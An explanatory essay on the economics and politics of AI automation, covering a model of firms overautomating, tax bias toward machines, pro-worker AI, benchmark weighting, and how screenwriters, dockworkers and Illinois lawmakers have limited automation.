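A firm that replaces workers can also hurt other firms, because those workers have less to spend and some of the money they stop spending would have gone to its rivals. In a model of this that two economists published in March 2026, firms automate so much that their own owners end up worse off.

Imagine a sector of identical firms that share customers' spending equally. Each firm has the same number of tasks and produces a fixed amount. Four quantities decide how much they automate:

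- **s** is what a firm saves when AI does a task, which is the wage minus the cost of the AI.
- **l** is the amount of sales the whole sector loses when a firm automates a task. It equals the pay that the worker loses and doesn't recover elsewhere, multiplied by the share of income that workers spend in the sector.
- **N** is the number of firms.
- **k** measures how quickly automation gets harder. When a firm has automated a share x of its tasks, installing AI for the next one costs k times x.

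A firm that automates one more task saves s and pays kx for the installation. It also loses some sales, but only its own share of them, l/N, because its rivals lose the rest. The firm keeps automating until the saving no longer covers these costs, which happens when s − l/N = kx. Each firm therefore automates a share of

x = (s − l/N)/k.

If the owners of all the firms decided together, they would count the whole of l. They would stop when s − l = kx, which gives

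x = (s − l)/k.

The gap between the two is l(1 − 1/N)/k. It is zero for a single firm and grows with the number of competitors.

Suppose a task costs 1 in wages or 0.30 with AI, so automating it saves s = 0.70. Workers spend half their income in the sector, and those who lose a task to AI recover 30% of the lost pay, so each automated task reduces spending in the sector by l = 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. With k = 1 and five firms, each firm bears only a fifth of that loss, 0.07, so it automates 0.70 − 0.07 = 0.63 of its tasks. The owners would all do better if every firm automated 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35 of its tasks.

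When firms automate 63% of tasks, each firm's profit rises by 2.2% of its old wage bill. If they all automated 35%, it would rise by 6.1%. But a firm that cut back to 35% on its own would lose 3.9% of its old wage bill, while its four rivals together would gain twice that. So knowing about the problem doesn't help any one firm, and a promise to hold back does little unless somebody can enforce it. In the model, a tax of 0.28 on each automated task would bring firms down to 35%. A tax on profits or a basic income for everyone wouldn't, because neither changes what a firm gains by automating one more task.

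### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. If they spent half, each firm would bear more of the lost sales and would automate 58% of its tasks, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

The model also fixes how much the sector produces. In reality, cheaper goods often sell in larger numbers, and firms may then need more people for the tasks AI can't do. The two economists did consider an AI that produces more per task than a person. Each firm then automates even more to win customers from its rivals, but none gains any because they all do the same.

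The economists' most important assumption is that only profits and wages count, which leaves out what buyers save. The sector produces the same goods however much it automates, so when spending falls, prices fall, and buyers save exactly what firms lose in sales. The table adds those savings to the example, with all figures as percentages of the wage bill before automation.

| | No automation | 35% automated | 63% automated |
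|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' income | 100 | 75.5 | 55.9 |
| Owners' extra profit | 0 | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| Buyers' savings | 0 | 12.3 | 22.1 |
| Total | 100 | 93.9 | 80.2 |

As the automated share rises from 35% to 63%, buyers gain 9.8 and owners lose 3.9. If only owners and buyers counted, the best share to automate would be 70%, more than firms choose. So most of the harm that firms do to one another is a gain to their customers, and that harm alone doesn't show that firms automate too much.

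In this example, workers lose far more than buyers gain, so the three groups together would be best off with no automation. This conclusion depends on assuming that workers recover only 30% of their lost pay and that their free time is worth nothing. If they recovered all of it, l would be zero, and firms would automate 70% of tasks, which would also be best for the three groups together. How quickly people find work that pays as well therefore matters much more than how many competitors a firm has. Workers have often suffered large and lasting losses of earnings after past layoffs, which is a reason to expect too much automation rather than too little.

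### Machines that hardly save anything

Automation is hardest to justify when the machine is barely cheaper than the person, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so" automation. Suppose a cashier costs a shop $20 an hour and a self-checkout machine costs $19. The cashier loses the job, but the shop saves only $1 an hour, which is too little to lower prices much or create work elsewhere. If the machine cost $5, the cashier would still lose the job, but the $15 saving could make many other people better off. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that examples like this leave out the useful things cashiers can do once they are free of the checkout. That is a fair point, but it helps the cashier only if such a job exists and pays about as well.

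Taxes can make so-so automation profitable. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%. It taxed software and equipment at about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. Suppose a shop pays $20 for a cashier's work, of which the cashier takes home $15, and a machine could do the same work for $18 plus $1 in tax. The shop chooses the machine, although it uses $18 of resources to replace work the cashier would have done for $15. The paper estimated that the best rates would be about 18% for labour and 27% for capital, and that moving to them would cut the range of automated tasks by 4.1% and raise employment by 4.0%. The welfare gain would be much smaller, equivalent to 0.38% more consumption, because people give up time to work.

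Critics dispute both the tax figures and the remedy. The think tank ITIF (2020), responding to an MIT report, argued that higher taxes on machinery would significantly slow wage growth. That is a stronger objection to taxing all machinery than to what the three economists suggest when the best tax rates aren't feasible. They distinguish between improving the machines used for tasks that are already automated and automating more tasks. One of their options would lower the tax on capital from 10% to 8.4% and add a 12.9% tax on automation, so that firms would automate only the tasks where a machine saves a lot. They estimate that this would raise employment by 1.6%.

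Automation may also go too fast because displaced workers can't borrow enough. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2023) starts from the fact that a displaced worker's income usually falls and then partly recovers. Workers who expect to earn more later would like to borrow now, but banks seldom lend much to people between jobs. Money is therefore worth more to these workers now than later, and firms don't take that into account when they decide how fast to automate. The problem would disappear if people could insure themselves against the automation of their occupation. In a simulation of the US economy, the best policy was a temporary tax on automation that began at about 5%, rose to 7% over a decade and fell to almost nothing by year 25. The tax lengthened the time for half the automation to happen from 15 years to 22. Displaced workers gained the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption,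 while other workers lost 0.19% and later generations 0.08%. Giving displaced workers about $20,000 each would help them as much, but the government would have to raise the money.

### Tools that make skills more valuable

These arguments are about how much firms automate. In their paper on pro-worker AI, Acemoglu and colleagues ask why companies build tools that replace skills instead of tools that make them more valuable. They compare five types of technology, and call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

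| Type of technology | Example | Effect on the value of workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Makes workers faster | An electric cable stripper | Up or down |
| Improves an existing machine | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down |
| Takes over tasks | A robot that installs cables | Down |
| Lets less expert people do a task | A clip that measures oxygen in the blood | Up for newcomers, down for experts |
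| Creates new tasks | Fibre-optic networks, which somebody has to plan and install | Up |

Only the last type is clearly pro-worker. An electrician with a faster tool may earn less if the price of the work falls by more than output rises. Of the hypothetical tools for aircraft mechanics, the Automator is not pro-worker and the Assistant is a mixed case. A third, Liftoff, would train the mechanics to maintain spacecraft, which hardly anyone does yet, so nobody would lose by it.

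The distinction helps to explain why workers welcome some labour-saving tools and fight others. Hollywood screenwriters happily adopted word processors, which saved them time, but in 2023 they went on strike partly over AI, which threatened to make story writing cheap.

One reason firms prefer to replace workers is that some earn more than they could elsewhere. Suppose a factory pays a welder $30 an hour, her best alternative pays $20, and a robot costs $24 an hour. The factory saves $6 an hour with the robot, but the economy loses $4 because it spends $24 to free up labor worth only $20 elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do aim automation at tasks like this. Managers may also want to depend less on a union, and a tool that makes staff more important would increase that dependence.

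Developers have their own reasons to favor automation. The leading AI companies already know how to sell it, and start-ups often build what those companies might buy. Many researchers also see a machine that surpasses people at everything as the field's highest goal. Those who expect it soon may consider tools that help people build expertise a waste of time. Workers sometimes add to the problem when they don't want to learn a new tool.

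Employers can use similar technology to help workers or to control them. A start-up and a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest made a digital assistant for cleaners, many of whom have disabilities. It explains tasks such as how to remove a stain, and checks photos of the finished work. Amazon's app for its delivery drivers probably uses similar technology, but apparently to monitor and control them. Acemoglu and colleagues say they can't predict which use employers will find more profitable.

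### Is "pro-worker" a useful idea?

Gans objects that the definition contradicts itself. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads it to more people tends to lower its price. Schooling does the same. Universal education ended the advantage that literate people had when few others could read. Hardly anyone would call universal education bad for workers, but it fits the type of technology that Acemoglu and colleagues classify as ambiguous.

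Gans also doubts that anyone can tell in advance which tools will qualify. An AI that helps teachers adapt lessons to each pupil, one of the proposed examples, might make experienced teachers more valuable, or it might let less experienced people teach well enough to compete with them. Gans would start from what the market fails to price, as economists did in making the case against pollution, and he thinks most of the proposed policies have no clear link to such a failure.

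The objection to the definition of "pro-worker" is convincing. "Good for workers" can mean good for those who have the skill now or for those who would like to have it, and their interests often conflict. But some of the failures that Acemoglu and colleagues describe are of the kind Gans asks for. The welder's $10 premium and the cashier's $5 in tax both make a firm's saving larger than the economy's gain, which we can see without defining "pro-worker". Gans's model of lost meaning adds another loss that firms and developers don't fully bear.

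### Work that people would hand over

The hotel may also fail to automate work that the receptionist would gladly hand over. Suppose she hates matching the day's card payments to the bills. For each hour of this work, software would cost the hotel $12 and save it $9, and she would give up $5 in pay to be rid of the task. Together they would gain $2, but the hotel would lose $3 unless she accepted a pay cut. Employers rarely cut someone's pay because the job has become nicer, so the hotel doesn't buy the software.

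Start-ups seem to pay little regard to workers' wishes, so the market probably won't supply the missing tools soon. One obstacle is the small number of users. For example, a tool might cost $220,000 to develop. If 500 people would pay $400 each for it and another 500 would pay $150 each, it is worth $275,000 to them in total. But the developer would earn only $200,000 by charging $400, or $150,000 by charging $150. Neither price covers the cost, so nobody builds the tool, even though it is worth more to its users than it costs to develop.

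Food couriers in China often have to phone customers to get into a building. Those with hearing impairments completed fewer orders and got more bad reviews than others with similar experience. In 2024, developers at one delivery platform added a chatbot that turns typed text into speech and the customer's speech into text. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the gap in reviews closed and that these couriers then outperformed the others, probably because they tend to work longer hours and stay longer in the job. Phones had offered voice assistants since 2011, and the chatbot probably took so long to arrive partly because it helps a small group of people who don't earn much. The platform could add it cheaply to its existing app and presumably gained from the extra orders.

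The person who uses a tool may also have no say in buying it. The teaching aid that Gans discusses would read short quizzes, work out what each pupil finds difficult, and suggest how to group the class. Many products aim to reduce the need for teachers, but this one doesn't exist yet. Acemoglu and colleagues are among those developing it with small companies and nonprofits, and they plan to test it first in a large Indian state. In the United States, 92% of school funding is public, so officials decide what to buy for teachers.

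Public money can create a market when officials want one. After a 2009 law paid US hospitals to adopt electronic health records and penalized those that didn't, the share using them rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. But many doctors have complained about the typing ever since, so public money doesn't guarantee that staff get what they want.

### Work that is hard to score

Developers also neglect work when they can't easily tell whether the AI did it well. A program is easier to check than a letter to an anxious patient. Developers improve AI agents partly by scoring them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compares 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks with the work of 1,016 US occupations. The benchmarks concentrate on programming, while most jobs and most pay are in other fields.

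Some researchers want to change what the scores reward. *JobBench* takes its tasks from the work that people most want to delegate, while other workplace benchmarks choose tasks mainly for their economic value. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, a proposal from May 2026, would keep the existing test questions but weight them by what workers want. Most benchmarks simply average all their questions, which tells an AI company that every question matters equally. The proposal instead derives the best weight for each question:

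weight = value × improvability ÷ (improvability + caution × noise)

Value is how much people want AI to improve at the work the question tests. Improvability is how much the score rises for a given amount of spending. Noise is how much the score varies by chance, for example between two training runs of the same model. Caution is how much the company dislikes risking money on an improvement that may not show up in its score.

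Suppose a question has a value of 4, and improvability and caution are both 1. Its weight is 4 without noise, 2 with noise of 1, and 1 with noise of 3. So even the best weights reward noisy work less, because a cautious company won't invest much in it anyway. Reweighting can steer developers towards wanted work that is easy to score, but wanted work that is hard to score needs better tests first.

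The researchers applied the idea to OLMES, a collection of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science, common sense and mathematics. They had a language model match each question to the kinds of work it was most relevant to, and valued each kind using the Stanford survey of workers. Weighted by relevance, only 6% of the matches were to work where people wanted both automation and AI's help, while 27% to 29% were to work where they wanted little or no AI. Every mathematics question in the comparison scored worse on workers' wishes than at least one general knowledge question.

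These figures don't show how much of the industry's effort goes to unwanted work. Companies now test agents on much longer tasks than multiple-choice questions, and a model that gets better at mathematics may also get better at budgeting. The researchers acknowledge that they counted only workers' wishes, not those of consumers, students and scientists. The idea is more useful than this first test of it, since it lets benchmark designers state whose wishes their scores serve.

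### When the law reserves the work for someone else

Licensing can stop people from using a tool even when it works and they want it. US nurse practitioners can make many diagnoses and give many treatments that only doctors used to, and better tools could extend the list. But the American Medical Association has opposed expanding their role for decades. If the law reserves a diagnosis for doctors, a company has little reason to build software that helps a nurse make it, even for a town that has a nurse but no doctor.

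Acemoglu and colleagues want governments to loosen such rules, citing research that generally finds licensing raises prices and has mixed effects on quality at best. Gans points out that doctors would hardly call this pro-worker. Doctors who enjoy diagnosis have the same reason as the hotel receptionist to want to keep it. Looser rules would let nurses hand over the paperwork and guesswork they don't want, but would also make it easier for hospitals to take away work that doctors want to keep.

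## Can a society decline to automate work that machines can do?

Licensing rules assume that a society can decide which work machines may do. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, think it can't. In *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), they call the choice between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them a false one. If they are right, there is little point in asking what machines should do, because firms will automate whatever is profitable to automate.

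### The argument that automation is inevitable

Barnett and colleagues argue that once the earlier pieces of a technology exist, somebody will take the next step, even if one inventor refuses. Their first piece of evidence is that inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day.

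Barnett and colleagues also point to bans that failed. Catholic monarchies censored printers but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years. They accept that regulators nearly ended nuclear power in the United States, but say this was easy because coal and gas did the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them.

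The last part of the argument is that firms that keep people in their jobs will fall behind firms that automate, and that the same will happen to countries. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, so the number of cleaners limits the number of clean rooms. A robot that works alone removes that limit, because factories can build more robots. Part of this argument fits a model of rival firms that two economists published in March 2026, in which a firm loses money if it alone holds back from automating.

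Barnett and colleagues welcome this future, partly because they expect it to bring medical cures. They end by advertising jobs for software engineers. That doesn't make them wrong, but a company that sells automation benefits if people think resistance is pointless. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025), himself a start-up co-founder, replies that people can still choose to develop some technologies before others.

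### Inventing a machine and using it

The aluminium example shows that if Hall hadn't found the process, somebody else would have, but it is much weaker evidence about who would use the process, or for what. Software that can hold a convincing therapy session will exist whatever any one state decides, but the state can still decide whether a clinic may put it in charge of patients. Barnett and colleagues' argument is about whether a technology will exist, and they concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". Most decisions about work are about where to use a technology.

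Their explanation of nuclear power also supports the view that a society can decline to automate. They say a technology is easy to hold back when an alternative works about as well for nearly the same price. For work that people already do, the alternative is a person. A shop that keeps a $20-an-hour cashier when a self-checkout costs $19 an hour gives up $1 an hour, so a town could insist on cashiers for a long time. If the machine cost $2 an hour, the cashier would cost ten times as much, and the town's shops would soon lose their customers to shops elsewhere. The argument from competition is therefore strong only for tasks that machines can do much more cheaply than people.

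Human cloning is the hardest case for those who argue that a society can only delay a technology. Nearly everyone has refused to clone humans, and they call this a genuine counterexample, but they add that one generation is too short to tell. If every refusal that has held so far counts as a delay that hasn't ended yet, it is hard to see what evidence could count against their claim.

Even a temporary delay can help workers. A 58-year-old crane operator needs only a seven-year delay to reach retirement at 65. In a simulation by Beraja and Zorzi, displaced workers were better off when a tax slowed automation. People who object to a machine may also get a different machine or a share of the savings. Such concessions are easier to win than a permanent refusal and have been more common.

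### Machine tools: two ways to automate the same work

After the Second World War, American engineers had two ways to automate the cutting of metal parts. General Electric developed the first, record-playback, in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made one part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it then repeated. In the second, numerical control, programmers converted a mathematical description of the part into instructions for the cutting tool.

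The US Air Force paid for numerical control, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed in the 1950s. *Social Choice in Machine Design*, a set of teaching notes, puts the military's spending on development at $62 million. It adds that the early results were poor and that the machines cost too much for small firms. The engineers had assumed the programs would be trivial to write, because they didn't know how much machinists knew.

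Numerical control nevertheless became the standard method. To explain why, the historian David Noble begins *Social choice in machine design* (1979) by criticizing the idea that technology develops along a single path and that society simply receives the effects. With record-playback, the program recorded a machinist's work, so the shop still depended on the machinist's skill. With numerical control, office staff wrote the program, which gave managers more control over how the work was done and how fast. In *Forces of Production*, Noble argues that large corporations, universities and the military shaped the technology to suit themselves. The Air Force could also afford to ignore costs that would have deterred an ordinary buyer.

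There are good objections to this. Record-playback had technical shortcomings, and a machine that copies a machinist can't cut a shape that no machinist can cut by hand, which matters for aircraft parts. Numerical control also didn't always take skill away from the shop floor. In an exchange in the New York Review of Books, Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die company in Michigan, wrote that small workshops had seen the opposite of deskilling. He agreed that aerospace firms had separated programming from cutting, but said such firms accounted for fewer than 10% of the machines in use. In the same exchange, James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired the history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers.

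Kuttner's letter weakens Noble's account of the effects more than his account of the choice. If the same machine made work duller in an aircraft plant and more skilled in a small workshop, its effects depended on how the owner organised the work, which is close to what Noble wanted to show. But nobody in this history declined to automate. Both methods automated cutting that machinists had done, and the machinists had no say in which one the Air Force paid for.

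### Screenwriters: AI may write, but it doesn't get paid

Hollywood's screenwriters had a say in automating their work because they could stop work together. Their 2023 strike ended with a contract that set limits on AI, and Fortune (2023) reported that many experts expected other labour disputes to follow its example.

The Writers Guild of America's union contract doesn't ban AI from scriptwriting, according to the guild's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A writer may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require it. The company must also tell a writer if any material it provides came from AI. AI output doesn't count as literary material, which matters because the first writer of a script earns more and gets more credit than someone who rewrites it.

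Suppose a first draft costs a studio $100,000 and a rewrite costs $40,000. Without the rule, the studio could generate a draft with AI, pay a writer $40,000 to fix it, and save $60,000. Under the rule, the writer who fixes the draft counts as its first writer and gets the full $100,000. The studio can still generate as many drafts as it likes, but it saves nothing on the fee. The writers thus removed the main financial reason to use AI against them.

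That contract has expired. Its replacement runs from May 2026 to May 2030 and, according to the WGA summary, keeps all the AI protections of 2023. The summary also says that a company must tell the union in writing if it licenses writers' scripts to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment, though the summary mentions no duty to pay. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the deal fairly light on AI, given how big the issue had become.

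The limits have therefore survived one renewal, but they have not prevented job losses. The same summary says that a contraction in the industry has reduced the number of jobs and strained the union's health fund. It doesn't attribute this to AI, but rules about who gets paid for a script don't help a writer whose show was never commissioned. The rules also apply only to projects the union covers, so a producer who hires no union writers can use AI to generate the whole script.

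### Dockworkers: one person for every crane

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts have kept some machines out altogether. In October 2024 their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), went on strike for three days, with 45,000 workers taking part (Fortune, 2025). They went back after the employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years, but the two sides still disagreed about automation. According to *US Port Labor Talks to Resume on Tuesday* (Baertlein, 2025), the employers said semi-automated cranes were key to staying competitive with ports elsewhere, most notably in China. The ILA said it welcomed new technology only when "a human being remains at the helm", and denied that machines were more productive than skilled people.

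Members approved a deal in February 2025, with nearly 99% voting in favour (Fortune, 2025). The full contract, published by the employers' group USMX, lasts until the end of September 2030. It bars employers from using some machines and lets them use others on conditions.

| Not allowed | Allowed on conditions |
|---|---|
| Terminals or cargo-handling equipment "devoid of human interaction" | Remotely operated cranes that stack containers in the yard |
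| Remotely operated cranes that load and unload ships | Other new technology, once the two sides have agreed on staffing or an arbitrator has ruled |
| Automation or AI for clerical work | Minor technology that doesn't change jobs or hours, if both sides agree |

For new yard cranes, the employer must provide at least one operator per machine whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, where the cranes do part of their work alone and workers lift and place containers by video. One person can therefore look after several cranes, while a traditional terminal has one or more operators for each. Under the one-operator rule, an employer still gets cranes that pack containers more tightly, but loses much of the saving because it can't use them to cut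 operators.

The union can't veto machines like these. When an employer wants to introduce one, local negotiators have 120 days to agree on terms. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter, and after that an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The union can therefore usually delay a new machine for about half a year and try to get jobs or training in return. An employer who breaks the rules owes $10,000 a day to a fund for the workers. Some clerks also get read-only access to the terminal's software, so they can see which people or machines have been doing their work.

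This approach is older than AI. When shipping containers began to replace loose cargo, which took far more people to load, the union got a payment on every ton of container cargo that its members hadn't packed or unpacked. Employers have paid the first of these royalties since 1960. Containers still replaced loose cargo, but dockworkers continue to receive a share of the gain from containers. The ban on full automation is more recent. Supply Chain Dive reported it as the most groundbreaking part of the previous contract, which expired in 2024, so the union has renewed it once.

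The ban has already run into difficulty in Virginia. The ILA sued the Virginia Port Authority in August 2025, alleging that automated cranes had been installed at a Norfolk terminal without the consultation the contract requires. Virginia law bars state agencies from bargaining with unions, so a separate operating company employs the dockworkers and is party to the contract. The authority argued that it therefore had no obligation to recognise the contract. A federal judge dismissed the suit in February 2026, mostly on technical grounds, leaving the merits undecided, and the union can file again (Chirls, *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*).

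By contrast, West Coast dockworkers, who belong to a different union, have let employers automate terminals since 2008 in return for better benefits, a pay guarantee and training. PMA (2025), a fact sheet from the West Coast employers' association, reports that paid hours grew more than twice as much at automated terminals as at the others between 2015 and 2021. If so, automation did not eliminate the work at those terminals. But the employers chose this comparison, and the automated terminals may have taken cargo from their neighbours, so hours could have risen there while falling along the coast as a whole.

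### Illinois: a law that reserves therapy for people

Unlike a union contract, which expires, a law lasts until it is repealed. In August 2025 Illinois adopted the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes if they take full responsibility for it, and they need the patient's written consent before AI works on a recorded session. They may not let AI talk to patients as a therapist would, make treatment decisions on its own, or detect emotions. The maximum fine is $10,000 per violation.

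IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a press release from the department that enforces the law, says the law will protect patients and the jobs of thousands of providers. It cites a news report about a chatbot that advised a fictional former addict to take "a small hit of meth" to get through the week. The state chapter of the social workers' association helped write the law.

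These reasons are mostly about how badly the machines perform, yet the law has no procedure for approving one that performs well. A chatbot that did better than human therapists in every trial would still be illegal. Many Americans object to AI therapists on principle and will think that is correct, but people who supported the law because of the story about the meth should want it to include a performance test.

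Other states have followed. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont and Nevada alongside Illinois. California's legislature passed a similar bill in August 2026 by 40 votes to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly. The governor vetoed it on 30 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Utah's milder law requires therapy chatbots to remind users that they are talking to a machine.

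The law stops companies from selling AI as therapy, but it can't stop people from using AI for therapy. It exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, and Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* expects residents to keep turning to general chatbots. The state relies on complaints to find violations, and the Daily Herald reported doubts about whether a company could comply simply by adding a disclaimer to its website. Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban* says that the maker of at least one therapy chatbot, Ash, has blocked users in Illinois. If that is typical, the law may remove chatbots designed for people in distress while general chatbots remain available.

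### When nobody asks

Most workers have no licence that reserves their work for them and no union that can close a port. Their employer buys a tool, and they learn about it when they are invited to training. They can still resist by ignoring the tool, doing the work by hand while claiming to have used it, or giving it so little information that its results are useless. Bainbridge described operators who were resisting more than forty years ago by switching their plant back to manual control at night.

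It is hard to know how common resistance to AI is among workers. In most occupations where people use AI, fewer than half of the workers use it, but many of the others may simply not need it or never have tried it. Workers who resist in secret also have a reason to hide it from surveys. Figures from companies that sell AI tools or training deserve particular caution, because those companies gain if employers see reluctance as a problem they can pay to fix.

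Quiet resistance can delay a tool in one office, but it can't improve the tool or win anyone a share of the savings. It also hides information that the employer needs. Suppose two nurses ignore software that predicts which patients will get worse. One has noticed that it misses patients with dark skin, and the other is afraid it will replace her. The hospital's records show the same low usage for both, and making the software compulsory would address neither concern. To address the first, the hospital should fix the software or stop using it, and to address the second, it should say clearly what will happen to jobs.

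Individual refusal works better when it is open and a group stands behind it. The Writers Guild tells its members to refuse if a company asks to transcribe their pitch meetings with AI, on the grounds that a transcript amounts to free written material. A writer who refused alone might seem difficult, but one who refuses on the union's instructions is following a rule that applies to every member.

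### Who can ask, and who pays

Four kinds of people or bodies can raise the question early enough to affect the answer, and they have quite different powers.

| Who asks | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Works councils, which employees elect in countries such as Germany | Withhold agreement to technology that can monitor staff, and negotiate compensation for layoffs | German councils can't usually forbid an employer to automate a task |
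| Unions | Bargain over staffing, pay and which machines to exclude | They need the power to strike, and contracts expire |
| Legislators | Reserve work for people, or require disclosure | Laws stop at the border and need enforcement |
| Large buyers, such as armed forces and school systems | Choose which design to pay for, or forbid a use | They may not consult the people who do the work |

The dockworkers' and writers' contracts each cover many employers at once, which helps to answer the argument from competition. A single terminal in Savannah that gave up remote ship cranes would worry about losing cargo to Charleston, but the dockworkers' contract binds both ports. A firm's promise to limit automation is worth little unless someone can hold its rivals to the same terms, and a union that can stop work along a whole coast can do that.

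Declining to automate work still costs money, and on the docks customers pay through freight charges. A rough calculation suggests that the staffing rule costs them little. Suppose a yard crane moves 25 containers an hour and its operator earns $63, the top hourly rate at the end of the contract. With one operator per crane, wages come to about $2.52 per container. If one operator could run four cranes, they would be $0.63. The rule then costs $1.89 per container, or less than a twentieth of a cent per pair if the container holds 5,000 pairs of shoes. The ban on fully automated terminals might cost much more, or very little if the union is right about productivity.

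Reserving therapy for human therapists burdens fewer people, but much more heavily. The California State Senate, in a press release supporting the vetoed bill, said that nearly a third of the state's residents live in areas with too few mental health providers. A patient who already has a therapist loses nothing when the law forbids AI therapy, but somebody on a six-month waiting list may be choosing between a chatbot and no help at all. A state that reserves therapy for people has a much better case if it also pays for more therapists, since otherwise those without one bear most of the burden of a principle that others hold.

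Rules that bind only some firms give the others an advantage. An importer in Chicago can bring goods in through either coast, so any cost that the East Coast contract adds makes the automated terminals in California slightly more attractive. A script written without union writers can end up on the same streaming service as one that took a year to write. These alternatives limit how much a refusal to automate can cost before customers go elsewhere, and the limit is lower for films, which can come from anywhere, than for ports.
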